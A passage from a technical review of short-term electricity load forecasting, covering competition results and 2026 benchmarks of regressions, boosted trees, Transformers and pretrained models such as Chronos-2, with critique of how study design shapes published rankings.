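| 2 | Similar past days, matched by day type and peak temperature | 11,849 |
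| 3 | Time series models, additive models and regressions, combined | 11,890 |
| 4 | Random forest and boosted trees, combined | 12,280 |
| 5 | Deep neural networks | 12,317 |
| 8 | Boosted trees | 14,263 |
| 9 | Average of the same weekday in the last three weeks, times 1.02 | 14,579 |
| – | Benchmark | 15,515 |

The winners' error was about 1% of the average load and 30% below the benchmark's. Several sophisticated entries did worse than the benchmark, while the ninth-placed team beat it with a one-line formula. The second-placed entrant, Hongqiao Peng of the Guangdong Power Grid Company, did not use a large collection of models.

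Because a month is a short test, Farrokhabadi and colleagues checked how much of the ranking could be due to luck. They resampled the 30 days 500 times, recalculated each team's skill score each time, and also compared the teams in pairs. The winners' lead over every other team held up, but the tests couldn't distinguish second place from fifth, so Peng's 41 kW margin over third place could be due to chance. Only nine teams clearly beat the benchmark. Florian Ziel, who came third, reports the test results differently, saying that the top three did not differ significantly.

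### How the winners adapted their models

Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude, who both worked with the French utility EDF, won the competition. Goude had also been on the teams that came third in 2012 and first in 2014, and all three entries included generalized additive models. These results are evidence of Goude's skill as much as of the strength of additive models.

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) reports that the winners first corrected the weather forecasts. In 2020 the temperature forecasts were wrong by 3.0 °C on average, while repeating the latest known temperature for the same hour gave an error of 2.1 °C. The winners cut the error to 1.7 °C with a regression on the forecast, its recent errors and the latest observed temperature. They treated cloud cover, air pressure and wind speed in a similar way.

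Next they fitted six kinds of model to data from before 2020, with a separate model for each hour of the day: an autoregression (a regression on past loads), a linear regression with weather and calendar terms, an additive model, a random forest, a random forest that corrected the additive model, and a small neural network. They then added a correction to each forecast, based on the model's errors in the latest 24 hours available. For a forecast of 8 am on Wednesday, the latest 8 am load available was Monday's, but the correction could use the error at 7 am on Tuesday.

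The third step let the models change over time. A state-space model treats its coefficients as moving quantities:

load(t) = θ(t)·x(t) + noise
θ(t) = θ(t − 1) + a small random change

Here x(t) is the list of inputs and θ(t) the list of coefficients. A procedure called the Kalman filter updates θ after each new load, and the more uncertain θ is, the larger the update. Suppose a model's only term gives 1,000 MW when θ is 1, and the actual load is 900 MW. If the uncertainty in θ amounts to 100 MW and the noise is 50 MW, the filter attributes 100²/(100² + 50²), or 80%, of the error to θ and lowers it to 0.92. If the uncertainty amounts to only 10 MW, the filter attributes nearly all of the error to noise and lowers θ only to 0.996.

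For the linear regression, x(t) is the weather, calendar and past load. For the additive model, it is the output of each fitted curve, so the curves keep their shapes and the filter only rescales them. For the neural network, it is the output of the last hidden layer. A random forest has no coefficients of this kind, so the winners refitted it every day, which gave an MAE of 15.0 MW.

The result depends heavily on how fast the coefficients can move. The winners tried several settings, including a new method of their own called VIKING, which estimates the speed of change from the data as it goes along. These are the errors over the 30 competition days, in MW:

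| Adaptation | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Coefficients assumed constant, re-estimated daily | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Speed of change estimated before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| VIKING | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Speed of change set from 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

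The linear regression and the additive model were the two most accurate models in January and February 2020, just before the lockdowns. A year later, without adaptation, both had larger errors than the benchmark's 15.5 MW. Adaptation halved the regression's error, and the adapted regression would have taken second place on its own. De Vilmarest and Goude calculated these figures afterwards with a later version of VIKING, so the comparison has some benefit of hindsight. Even so, the choice of adaptation affected accuracy far more than the choice between a regression and a neural network.

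The contest did not test forecasts made in the first days of a shock, because by January 2021 the teams had about ten months of data from after the change. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same models would cope with another sudden event.

### Combining forecasts

Finally, the winners combined their models, updating the weights every day, separately for each hour, according to each model's past errors. Combining 28 adapted models gave an MAE of 10.9 MW, against 11.2 MW for the best single one. The gain is small, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best.

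During the contest, the team had 72 candidate models. Starting from none, they repeatedly added whichever model most reduced the error in the last month of known data. The error fell quickly at first, then rose slowly as the set grew too large. They kept changing the procedure, and for 8 February they relied on a single regression because it had done well the week before. They later found that a bug had disabled two of their models in the first week. If they had kept their first strategy throughout, their MAE would have been 10.51 MW rather than 10.84 MW.

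Ziel (2022), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition*, relied even more on combination. The organisers had not labelled holidays, so he first identified several by eye, estimated their effect with a large regression, and replaced the load on those days with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. This kept a holiday from distorting the next week's forecast. He then fitted exponential smoothing, autoregressions, additive models and regressions with hundreds of inputs, using histories of 28 days to about three years. Models fitted to short histories adjust quickly to new habits, while long histories contain more examples of rare events and of each season.

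The simplest form of his combination rule gives model k a weight proportional to

exp(−η × accumulated past loss of model k)

If η is 0.1, a model whose accumulated loss is 10 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight. Ziel's version also adjusts η from the data, then smooths the weights across the 24 hours as a compromise between one set of weights for the whole day and a separate set for each hour. For 1 February his procedure chose five models: three regressions, one additive model and one exponential smoothing model. The additive model tended to forecast too low that day and the smoothing model too high, so their errors partly cancelled. Combining reduced the error by about 10% on the data he used for tuning and by about 4% in the competition.

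Ziel also tested boosted trees and neural networks, but they didn't improve the combination. He suggests that the main influences on this city's load were close to linear. The fourth- and fifth-placed entries show that trees and neural networks could still be competitive. All these entries predate large pretrained forecasters such as Chronos.

Three of the top four teams combined several models. Farrokhabadi and colleagues point out that a utility has to maintain every model in the combination, and doubt that the small gain always justifies the work. Combining models is easier to justify where demand may change suddenly, because the combination can give more weight to whichever models recover first.

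### A later claim to have beaten the winners

The organisers published the loads after the contest, and other researchers have since used them. Vilaça, Costa and Costa Filho (2023), in *A Hybrid Deep Neural Network Architecture for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, report an MAE of 2,362 kW, less than a quarter of the winners' error. Their network reads 24 hours of observed load and weather and predicts the next hour. The competitors had the much harder task of forecasting 16 to 40 hours ahead using weather forecasts. Even on the same task, the result would be weaker evidence than a contest result, because researchers who can see the actual loads can keep revising a model until it predicts them well.

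### Scoring the peak in three ways

Hong's laboratory organised the BigDEAL Challenge 2022, which attracted 78 teams and scored the size, timing and shape of each day's peak separately. In the qualifying match, described in *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results* (Hong and Shukla, 2022), teams forecast a year of load from known temperatures. About 40 teams completed each of the three categories, but only 14 teams in all beat the regression benchmark in any of them.

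The final used loads from three US distribution companies and forecast rather than observed temperatures. The organisers scored the size of the peak by MAPE. For timing, they gave 1 penalty point for a miss of one hour, 4 for two hours, 6 for three, 8 for four and 10 for anything longer. For shape, they divided each day's loads by that day's peak, did the same with the forecasts, and added up the absolute differences over the five hours around the actual peak.

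The shape score reduces the double penalty. On the evening with a load of 16,000 MW and a one-hour peak of 20,000 MW, a forecast that puts the right peak one hour late has a shape error of 0.2 in each of two hours, or 0.4 in total. A flat forecast divided by its own peak is 1 in every hour, so it has an error of 0.2 in each of four hours, or 0.8 in total. The shape score therefore ranks the flat forecast second, whereas MAE ranked it first.

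The rankings did differ between the three scores. Heidrich, Hertel and colleagues (2024), in *Using conditional Invertible Neural Networks to perform mid-term peak load forecasting*, give the top five of the 13 teams on the final leaderboard:

| Place | Peak size | Peak timing | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amperon | KIT-IAI | KIT-IAI |
| 2 | Overfitters | Amperon | Amperon |
| 3 | peaky-finders | BelindaTrotta | Overfitters |
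| 4 | Team SGEM KIT | Overfitters | X-Mines |
| 5 | KIT-IAI | X-Mines | SheenJavan |

Amperon, a forecasting company, won the BigDEAL Challenge 2022 overall. The KIT-IAI team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, won on timing and shape but came fifth on size. Only four teams beat the regression benchmark on all three scores (Hong and Shukla, 2022, *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Final Leaderboard*). None of the scores measured the value of decisions made from the forecasts, but the *IEEE-CIS Technical Challenge on Predict+Optimize for Renewable Energy Scheduling* (IEEE DataPort, 2021) judged entrants on battery and building schedules.

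Heidrich and colleagues, of the KIT-IAI team, used a generative neural network to produce full 24-hour load profiles meant to resemble real ones, given the weather, the calendar and the expected average load. They had expected this to suit the shape score. For the first of the three companies, the network's shape error was 0.061, compared with 0.105 for an ordinary neural network that forecast each hour separately. Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023), in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, also placed high in the competition, using boosted trees.

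Donaldson and colleagues, the peaky-finders team, compared their own models across all six rounds. The average error in peak size was 5.31% for their regression, 5.26% for boosted trees, and 5.05% for the average of the two forecasts. The averaged forecast was also better than either model on timing and shape. When they trained the regression to put more weight on hours near the peak, its error in peak size hardly changed (5.29%), but its timing score got 18% worse.

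The hour of the daily peak varied little in summer, with a standard deviation of about one hour within a month. In winter the standard deviation reached six hours, because some days peaked in the morning and others in the evening. The plain regression was often as good as the more complicated models in summer, and every model predicted the timing less accurately in November and December. Like the winners of the post-COVID contest, the team lost accuracy by changing methods between rounds. Dropping one of their temperature adjustments in the second round made their timing score 7% worse.

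All the models forecast peak size badly in September and October, when the team's average forecast was off by about 7.7%. Hurricane Florence had cut power to many customers in mid-September 2018, and the training data contained nothing like it. Donaldson and colleagues doubt that such an event belongs in a competition that replays old data. Contestants in 2022 could have looked up the storm, but those who used only the supplied data had no warning. An operator in 2018 would have known it was coming and could have lowered the forecast by hand.

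## Controlled benchmarks of classical, learned and pretrained models

Competition results depend on the skill of the teams as well as on their methods. In a controlled benchmark, one group of researchers runs every method on the same data, with the same inputs and the same score, but the result still depends on how well the group sets up each method, and it may not know them all equally well. Six benchmarks from 2026 cover most of the current model families and seem to contradict each other. A Transformer is the best model in one and close to the worst in another, and the results for linear models vary just as much. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the amount of data, the weather data used and the strength of the models being compared.

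### One linear model in last place, another in first

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, compared ten methods at three levels of the grid. Their largest series is the hourly load of a control area covering the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which averages about 6,500 MW. They also used 200 low-voltage feeders (the cables that supply a street or two) in the same state, and 287 customers of a Portuguese energy company. Every hour, each model forecast the next 96 hours from past load, weather and the calendar. The researchers tried 100 configurations of each model they trained, and they retrained the control-area and feeder models every month. These are some of the mean absolute errors:

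| Method | Control area (MW) | Feeders (kW) | Customers (% of mean load) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last day of the same type | 355 | 5.51 | 10.4 |
| Linear model | 238 | 3.99 | 9.8 |
| Boosted trees | 186 | 3.49 | 8.9 |
| LSTM | 164 | 3.41 | 9.1 |
| Transformer | 144 | 3.18 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained, used as it is) | 187 | 3.22 | 7.9 |

On the control area, the Transformer's error was 23% below that of the boosted trees and 40% below that of the linear model. Its error was 9% below that of the trees on the feeders and 10% below on the customers. The linear model was the worst of the trained models everywhere, but it is a poor substitute for a classical load regression. It computes one weighted sum for each forecast hour and includes temperature only as a linear term, so it can't represent load that rises in both heat and cold. As Hertel and colleagues acknowledge, the errors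 are also lower than an operator could expect. The models received each hour's load without delay, and for the control area and the customers they received the weather that actually occurred.

Guité-Vinet, Blondin Massé and Beaudry (2026), in *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting*, got the opposite result for linear models. They used hourly load from Ontario, Panama and the territory of American Electric Power (AEP) in the eastern and midwestern United States, with up to four years for training and the last year, or part of one, for testing. Their inputs were load, weather and holidays, and they treated the weather as known without error. DLinear splits the last week of load into a smooth trend and a remainder and forecasts each with a weighted sum. It had the lowest MAPE in eight of nine combinations of grid and horizon. The table compares it with two of its four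 neural rivals, TiDE, a network of densely connected layers, and PatchTST, a Transformer:

| Grid | Days ahead | DLinear (%) | TiDE (%) | PatchTST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 1 | 2.92 | 3.49 | 4.11 |
| Ontario | 7 | 4.92 | 5.61 | 5.71 |
| Panama | 1 | 3.69 | 3.94 | 4.53 |
| Panama | 7 | 5.35 | 5.34 | 5.32 |
| AEP | 1 | 3.49 | 4.29 | 5.89 |
| AEP | 7 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 8.77 |

The models compared with DLinear were small. The PatchTST in this study had about 104,000 weights, while the Transformer that performed best on the German control area had more than a million and was trained on at least nine years of data. Guité-Vinet and colleagues trained each model only once and say that the differences are descriptive. They also trained every model to minimise MAPE, which favours forecasts that are too low, so the ranking might change under another measure. They fitted one truly classical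 model, a seasonal ARIMA with weather inputs, but left it out of the scores because they had estimated it on the whole history, including the test period.

The study therefore shows that a linear model using a week of recent load can beat small networks on whole-grid load, but it does not show that the model would beat large ones. Neither study seems biased towards its own proposed model. The new Transformer that Hertel and colleagues designed did worse than the standard one on all three datasets, and the compact model that Guité-Vinet and colleagues proposed had the highest one-day error on all three grids.

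### How much history a network needs

Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, compared ten learned models for forecasting New England's total daily load. The models used 118 inputs for each day: observed weather in six cities, the calendar, counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and load 1, 7, 14 and 30 days earlier. They trained the models on 770 days, tuned them on the next 165 and tested them on the following 165, from late August 2022 to early February 2023.

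CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, had an RMSE of 8,316 MWh and a MAPE of 1.87%. A Transformer had an RMSE of 21,294 MWh and an LSTM 22,808 MWh, both with a MAPE above 5%. The obvious explanation is that the networks had too few examples. They had 770 days of data from which to learn the weekly cycle, the holidays and the effect of temperature, whereas the German Transformer had roughly 79,000 hours. Boosted trees do better with short records because each tree is small and uses inputs the analyst has already prepared.

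Ghanavati and Mosallaei fed features extracted by a Transformer to tree models. Adding these features raised CatBoost's error to 9,068 MWh and also raised the errors of two other boosted-tree programs. Only the random forest improved, by less than 2%. These results give little support to their conclusion that the Transformer is useful for extracting features.

A longer record can also include conditions that no longer hold. When Ghanavati and Mosallaei removed the COVID-19 inputs, CatBoost's test error fell slightly, to 8,177 MWh. The model had learned a link between case counts and load in 2020 and 2021, but by late 2022 people's habits had settled and that link was misleading.

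New England's operator could not reach 1.87% by adopting the model, because the model's most important input, the previous day's total load, is still incomplete when the day-ahead forecast is due. Without any of the past loads, CatBoost's RMSE was 36% higher. Hourly errors can also cancel out in a daily total. In the invented evening used earlier, the hourly MAPE was 3.0%, but the forecast total over the five hours was only 1.25% too low. The study has no regression and no simple reference forecast, and its test period contains only one week of summer.

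### What weather data add

Hong and Lee (2026), in *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting*, tested five neural networks on hourly load from six US grids between 2022 and 2025. The networks used the last 240 hours to forecast the next 24 to 168 hours. Two, S-Mamba and PowerMamba, are neural state space models, which update a running summary of the past hour by hour and are much larger than the state-space regressions that won the post-COVID competition. The other three are an LSTM, PatchTST and iTransformer. PatchTST cuts the load history into 16-hour blocks and weighs the blocks against each other. iTransformer treats each whole series, such as load or temperature, as a single item and weighs the series against each other.

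PatchTST had the lowest MAPE in 15 of 30 combinations of grid and horizon when the models used only past load and the calendar as inputs. Its MAPE averaged 5.59%, against 5.72% for PowerMamba and 6.83% for the LSTM. Errors grew quickly with the horizon. On PJM's grid, the lowest MAPE was 3.0% over one day and 6.9% over seven days.

Hong and Lee then added temperature, humidity, wind, sunlight and cloud cover to the one-day forecasts, included a seventh grid, and reported that the ranking reversed. iTransformer's MAPE fell by 1.62 percentage points on average and PatchTST's by only 0.52. Averaged over the seven grids, their figures give this picture:

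| Model | MAPE with load only (%) | MAPE with weather (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | 3.61 | 2.90 |
| PatchTST | 3.63 | 3.11 |
| PowerMamba | 3.69 | 2.94 |
| LSTM | 4.26 | 3.90 |
| iTransformer | 4.84 | 3.23 |

Adding weather data changed the ranking of the models but did not reverse it. iTransformer gained the most because it started from the worst position, with almost nothing to weigh when load is its only series. Giving it the hour and the day of the week as extra series, without any weather, also helped. Even with weather data, it was still behind PatchTST on average and on four of the seven grids. The two state space models moved clearly ahead of PatchTST, with the lowest error on five grids.

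The benefit of weather data also depended on the grid. In New England, adding it cut the lowest error from 5.86% to 3.62%. In California, where the climate is mild, the lowest error was slightly higher with weather data (3.19%) than without it (3.12%).

The size of these gains is uncertain. Hong and Lee used a rolling test over two years for the weather comparison, and they warn against comparing its errors with the main benchmark's. Yet the load-only errors in the weather comparison match the main benchmark's to the second decimal on all six shared grids. If only the weather results come from the rolling test, part of the apparent gain reflects a different test period. The tests also used observed weather, not forecasts. The study includes no regression, boosted trees or naive forecast, so its results rank the neural networks but don't show whether any of them improves on those methods.

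### The gap to operators' own forecasts

None of the six benchmarks scores an operator's forecast on the same hours as the models. The nearest thing is a set of published day-ahead errors that Hong and Lee quote for three grids, shown here beside the lowest one-day error among their five networks:

| Grid | Operator's MAPE (%) | Best network, load only (%) | Best network, observed weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
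| PJM | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| New England | 2.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Texas | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

A network did better than the operator's figure only in Texas, where the two figures cover different periods because the operator's comes from a 2021 presentation. The comparison also favoured the network. It was given the day's actual weather, while the operator had to forecast it. It also forecast only the 24 hours after its last observation, whereas a forecast issued on Tuesday morning for the whole of Wednesday reaches more than 38 hours ahead. On the other two grids the networks were well behind despite these advantages. Hong and Lee attribute the gap to practices they deliberately left out, including combining several models, retraining frequently and having staff correct the forecasts.

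### How a pretrained model forecasts a grid it was not trained on

All the models so far learned from the series they had to forecast, except for the pretrained Chronos-2. Unlike the original Chronos, it doesn't turn the load history into symbols. It and other recent pretrained models work in three steps:

1. The software cuts the recent history into blocks, for example of 32 values, and converts each block into a list of numbers. At 15-minute resolution a block covers eight hours, so three weeks of load make about 63 blocks.
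2. The network compares the blocks with each other. During its original training, it repeatedly had to fill in hidden parts of series, and doing this well required it to pick up general patterns such as daily cycles, weekly cycles and trends.
3. It outputs several quantiles for each future time step. The middle one can serve as a single forecast.

The pretrained model's weights stay fixed, so everything specific to the new grid comes from the context, which is the history supplied with the request. Some models also accept other series, including future values such as a temperature forecast or a holiday flag. Chronos-2 was trained to use these largely on artificial series in which one variable drives another.

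This suits a small utility or a newly built substation, but relying on the context is also a weakness. Chronos-2 accepts at most 8,192 time steps, which is 341 days of hourly data. When it forecasts Christmas, the previous Christmas is outside that window, while a model trained on nine years of data can learn from nine Christmases.

Hertel and colleagues found large errors of this kind on their control area. The most recent holiday before Good Friday 2024 had fallen on a Saturday and barely changed the load, and Chronos-2 forecast too much load for Good Friday. It also missed the long weekend after Ascension Day and forecast too much load for Christmas Eve, which is not an official holiday in Germany, although many people take the week off. Adding flags for long weekends and school holidays reduced its MAE from 187 to 180 MW, still 25% above the Transformer's.

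### Pretrained models against trained ones

The broadest comparison is *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 54 series, mostly European, from nine categories including load, household use, wind and solar output, prices and car charging. It tests six pretrained models against random forests and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on forecasts up to 288 time steps ahead, or three days at the usual 15-minute resolution. It also handles weather more carefully than most, giving the models only archived weather forecasts that had been available at least nine hours before the start of the forecast.

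Across all nine categories, one of which is load, Chronos-2 had a median error of 0.472 against 0.611 for XGBoost, where the error is the RMSE divided by the average size of the series. In the load category, which mixes national demand with industrial sites, Chronos-2 had a median error of 0.038 with weather and calendar inputs and 0.041 without them. Its error with those inputs was 27% lower than that of the better of two XGBoost versions (0.052). Toto-2.0, a pretrained model that can't use weather, had the lowest error, 0.036. TimesFM, another pretrained model, did much worse with weather (0.106) than without it (0.037). Training Chronos-2 further on each individual series raised its load error to 0.140, probably because it overfitted.

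For household load, the pretrained models had almost no advantage. Chronos-2 with weather data had a median error of 79.1% of average load, and XGBoost 78.3%. Errors fell steadily as Obermeier and colleagues summed the load of more sites.

These results overstate how well pretrained models do on whole grids. The score is a median over many short test windows, so large errors on a few days around a holiday hardly affect it. The test period is also only about 47 days for most series. Hertel and colleagues averaged over two full years, including holidays, and found that Chronos-2 only matched boosted trees on the German control area. Obermeier and colleagues also left out networks trained for each series, which were the strongest competitors on that control area.

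Pretrained models do best at short horizons. For the control area, boosted trees had the lowest error one hour ahead, the pretrained Chronos-2 from two to six hours, and the trained Transformer at longer horizons. For the Portuguese customers, Chronos-2 had the lowest error for the first 31 hours. With one week of context it barely beat the naive forecast, but with a month it was nearly as accurate as with the full window.

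### Could the test series have been in the pretraining data?

Anyone can download national grid load data, so a model pretrained on public data may already have been trained on the series used to test it. Its forecasts could then partly reflect memorized data. This happened, at least to some extent, in the German benchmark, where Chronos-2's pretraining collection included the training years of the Portuguese customer data. This was the only one of the three datasets on which Chronos-2 came first. It beat the Transformer by about 1% on average because of large gains on the customers that were hardest to forecast. The Transformer was significantly better on 39% of the individual customer series, and Chronos-2 on 14%.

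Obermeier and colleagues checked their 54 series against the pretraining sources that developers have disclosed and found no overlap. The only related series covered Spanish load, generation and prices. They also repeated the model comparison on the data least likely to have leaked, such as a private district heating record and recently released feeder data. On these data, the median error was 0.38 for Chronos-2 and 0.46 for XGBoost, so most of the lead remained. This is good evidence for those kinds of series, but none of them is the load of a whole grid, and some developers don't publish their full list of sources. For national load, the safest test is a forecast recorded before the day arrives.

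### Average hours and high-demand hours

Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, asked whether the best model on average is also the best when demand is high. They forecast the next day in half-hour steps for 115 Swiss postal areas, 387 British substations and 485 British feeders, over a full year from March 2024. The inputs were past load per smart meter, weather and the calendar. An interval counted as high-demand if its load reached 80% of a recent peak level, the 99th percentile of the previous 14 days. The table gives the mean absolute error as a share of that level:

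| Method | Areas, all hours | Areas, high demand | Substations, all hours | Substations, high demand | Feeders, all hours | Feeders, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 7 days | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.199 |
| Boosted trees | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.173 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.138 |

The rankings agree for the postal areas, where Chronos-2 was best both over the whole year and when demand was high. They differ for the feeders, lower in the network, where averaging the last seven days gave the lowest error of all six methods over the whole year but the highest when demand was high. The average flattens peaks, which adds little error in ordinary hours but a lot in the hours that can overload a cable.

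Chronos-2's lead in high-demand hours is harder to interpret because the researchers used its 65% or 70% quantile instead of its median. They chose the higher quantile partly because it did better when demand was high, while the trees and the averages gave a single forecast with no added margin. Raising a forecast tends to reduce its error on hours selected because demand turned out high. For the earlier bell curve, with a mean of 10,000 MW and a standard deviation of 300 MW, the forecast with the lowest MAE on hours when load exceeded 10,300 MW is about 10,420 MW, which is much too high on most days.

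At the substations, moving from the 65% to the 70% quantile cut Chronos-2's high-demand error by 7%. Chronos-2 led the trees there by 29%, and its use of a high quantile may account for a good part of that. A fair test would have had the trees forecast a high quantile too. The trees were also at a disadvantage because Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained them on a single block of 90 days, so they had to forecast summer from spring. Over all hours, they did worse than a seven-day average at every level. These objections weaken the Swiss result less than the others, because Chronos-2 led there over all hours, where raising the forecast gives no advantage.

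### Which family leads under which conditions

The table sorts the main findings by the features that seem to determine how the models rank. Each lead compares errors within one study, so leads are not comparable between rows.

| Sorted by | Setting | Lowest error | Lead | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Control area, about 6,500 MW | Transformer trained on that grid | 23% over boosted trees, 40% over a plain linear model | Hertel and colleagues |
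| Aggregation | 200 feeders | Transformer, with Chronos-2 1% behind | 9% over trees, 20% over linear | Hertel and colleagues |
| Aggregation | Single households | No clear leader | Chronos-2 and XGBoost within about 1% | Obermeier and colleagues |
| Horizon | Two to six hours, control area | Chronos-2 | Small | Hertel and colleagues |
| Horizon | One day, whole grids, up to four years of training data | DLinear | 6–19% over the next-best network | Guité-Vinet and colleagues |
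| Horizon | Seven days, same grids | DLinear on two, a tie on the third | 12–13% on the two | Guité-Vinet and colleagues |
| History | 770 daily totals | Boosted trees | 61% over a Transformer | Ghanavati and Mosallaei |
| History | One week to three months of context | Pretrained models | 27% over trees (Chronos-2, load series) | Obermeier and colleagues |
| Weather | None, six US grids | PatchTST | 2% over PowerMamba | Hong and Lee |
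| Weather | Observed, one day ahead | Neural state space models | 7% over PatchTST | Hong and Lee |

No benchmark in the table includes the regression that practitioners use, with a separate temperature curve for each hour and terms for holidays. Their linear models are cruder, so the 40% gain on the German control area is probably more than a Transformer would achieve over a good regression. In the competitions, better regressions forecast the size of the daily peak almost as accurately as boosted trees, and did slightly better than a neural network when both adapted to new data every day.

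A regression is therefore still competitive for the total load of a city or a larger area when the record covers only a few years and someone keeps the model up to date. It is least competitive when there are many years of hourly data, several days to forecast and good weather inputs. Even then, most of the gain comes from learning the shape of the response to weather and the calendar from the data, and the choice of network matters less. On the German control area, replacing the linear model with boosted trees cut average error by 52 MW. Replacing the trees with a convolutional network, the best trained model that was not a Transformer, cut it by another 30 MW, and replacing that with the Transformer cut it by 13 MW more.

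## How study design decides the published rankings

Two groups of researchers can test the same models on similar loads, split their data chronologically, publish every setting and still rank the models in opposite orders. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the grids, and the rest comes from choices that readers rarely check, such as the form of the inputs, the effort spent on the rival models, the source of the weather data and the length of the test.

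### The same network with two kinds of input

Xing and Kaheh (2026), in *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, tried to remove one source of disagreement by giving five learned models identical inputs. They fitted the models to hourly demand from 2021 and 2022, tuned them on the first half of 2023 and tested them on the second half. Every model received a table with one row per hour, containing calendar variables, the weather, the load 1, 24 and 168 hours earlier and some rolling averages, and forecast a single hour from each row. They scaled the load to between 0 and 1, so their RMSEs have no unit. They also reported R², the share of the variation in load that the forecast accounts for, which doesn't depend on the scale.

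| Model | Inputs | RMSE (scaled) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Table | 0.018 | 0.994 |
| Random forest | Table | 0.030 | 0.983 |
| Transformer | Table | 0.111 | 0.759 |
| LSTM | Table | 0.140 | 0.626 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Table | 0.164 | 0.757 |
| LSTM, same size and settings | Ordered windows of past hours | 0.002 | 0.970 |

Tree-based models easily outperformed the LSTM when Xing and Kaheh trained it on single table rows with three past loads each, which gave it no sequence of hours to learn from. When they retrained it on ordered windows of the last 24 or 168 hours, its RMSE fell by more than an order of magnitude.

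The LSTM's much lower error in the last row does not show that it beat LightGBM, because the two LSTM errors are on different scales. Dividing the squared RMSE by 1 − R² gives the variance of the load, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the first LSTM run and 0.014 for the second. Judged by R², the windows cut the LSTM's error by about 70%, to roughly 0.04 on the first scale, which is still about twice LightGBM's error.

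The windows also contain more information than the table, which has only three past loads and some averages. Lengthening the window from 24 to 168 hours cut the LSTM's error by a further 18%, but Xing and Kaheh didn't give the trees the extra hours. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of more data.

The study doesn't compare its models with linear regression, ARIMA or a naive forecast. These comparisons matter more than usual here because the models forecast one hour ahead and know the previous hour's load, which is a decent forecast by itself. Day-ahead forecasters don't have that load, so the ranking may not apply to their task.

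### Equal inputs or equal effort

Giving every model identical inputs can put some models at a disadvantage. It tests how well each model handles one particular table of inputs, whereas an operator choosing a model wants to know how well each performs when properly set up. For that purpose, equal tuning effort matters more than identical inputs. Every model should have access to the same information, limited to what was known when the forecast was due, in whatever form suits it.

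In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) let each of their eight models use whatever inputs it could handle, but they tuned the models unevenly. They trained four models from scratch, choosing each one's structure by a search on New England data and reusing it on two other grids. Those four all saw 168 hours of history, while for the pretrained models the researchers tried several lengths and kept the best. Chronos-2 was the only pretrained model they trained further on each grid. It had the lowest errors when future weather was either unknown or known exactly, and some of that lead may be due to the extra tuning and training.

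The choice of what to predict can change how models rank. Bansal (2026), in *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, used more than eight years of load data from Chandigarh, India, to compare models predicting the load itself with the same models predicting its change from one hour to the next. One hour ahead, predicting the change more than halved every model's MAPE. A day ahead, it still helped the LSTM and the Transformer, but LightGBM did better predicting the load directly, because errors accumulated when Bansal added up its predicted changes. Using the same target for every model can therefore favour some of them.

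### Rivals that nobody tuned

Researchers have long complained about weak comparisons. Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001), in *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, reviewed 40 papers from the 1990s to find out why many forecasters still doubted neural networks. None of the papers reported a naive forecast, so readers couldn't tell how hard each grid was to forecast. Only ten compared the network with a standard linear model. Hippert and colleagues suspected that so few did because fitting a good regression takes as much work as fitting the network.

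Hippert and colleagues also thought most of the networks were too large. A network that outputs all 24 loads of a day at once gets one training example per day, so a year of data gives it 365 examples, and some of these networks had thousands of weights. They expected such networks to fit the past closely and forecast badly. Later evidence supports this criticism less than the others. The Transformer tested on the German control area was far larger, but after training on many years of hourly data, it had the lowest error on data it had not seen.

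The other faults persist. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) reports that many papers on uses such as battery control either omit a description of their forecasting model or use the actual future load in place of a forecast. Suyono, Syakur and Bakhtiar (2025) complain in *The Limits of Forecasting* that most comparative studies declare a winner on a gap such as 4.5% against 4.8% MAPE without testing whether it could be due to chance. Several of the 2026 benchmarks still lack a naive forecast.

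### Tomorrow's weather, known exactly

Most of the papers that Hippert and colleagues reviewed gave their networks observed weather instead of forecasts, which was standard practice then and remains common. This makes every model look more accurate than it would be in use. It can also change the models' ranking, because some depend more on the weather than others.

Kaljevic and colleagues measured the effect on three grids. They first gave the models exact future values of temperature and other inputs, then added random noise. To set the size of the noise, they fitted an ARIMA model to each input and measured how far its forecasts missed. The table gives the day-ahead MAPE of Chronos-2, after its further training, and of TimesNet, a convolutional network trained on each grid:

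| Grid | Model | No future inputs (%) | Exact (%) | Noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | Chronos-2 | 3.23 | 1.67 | 2.46 |
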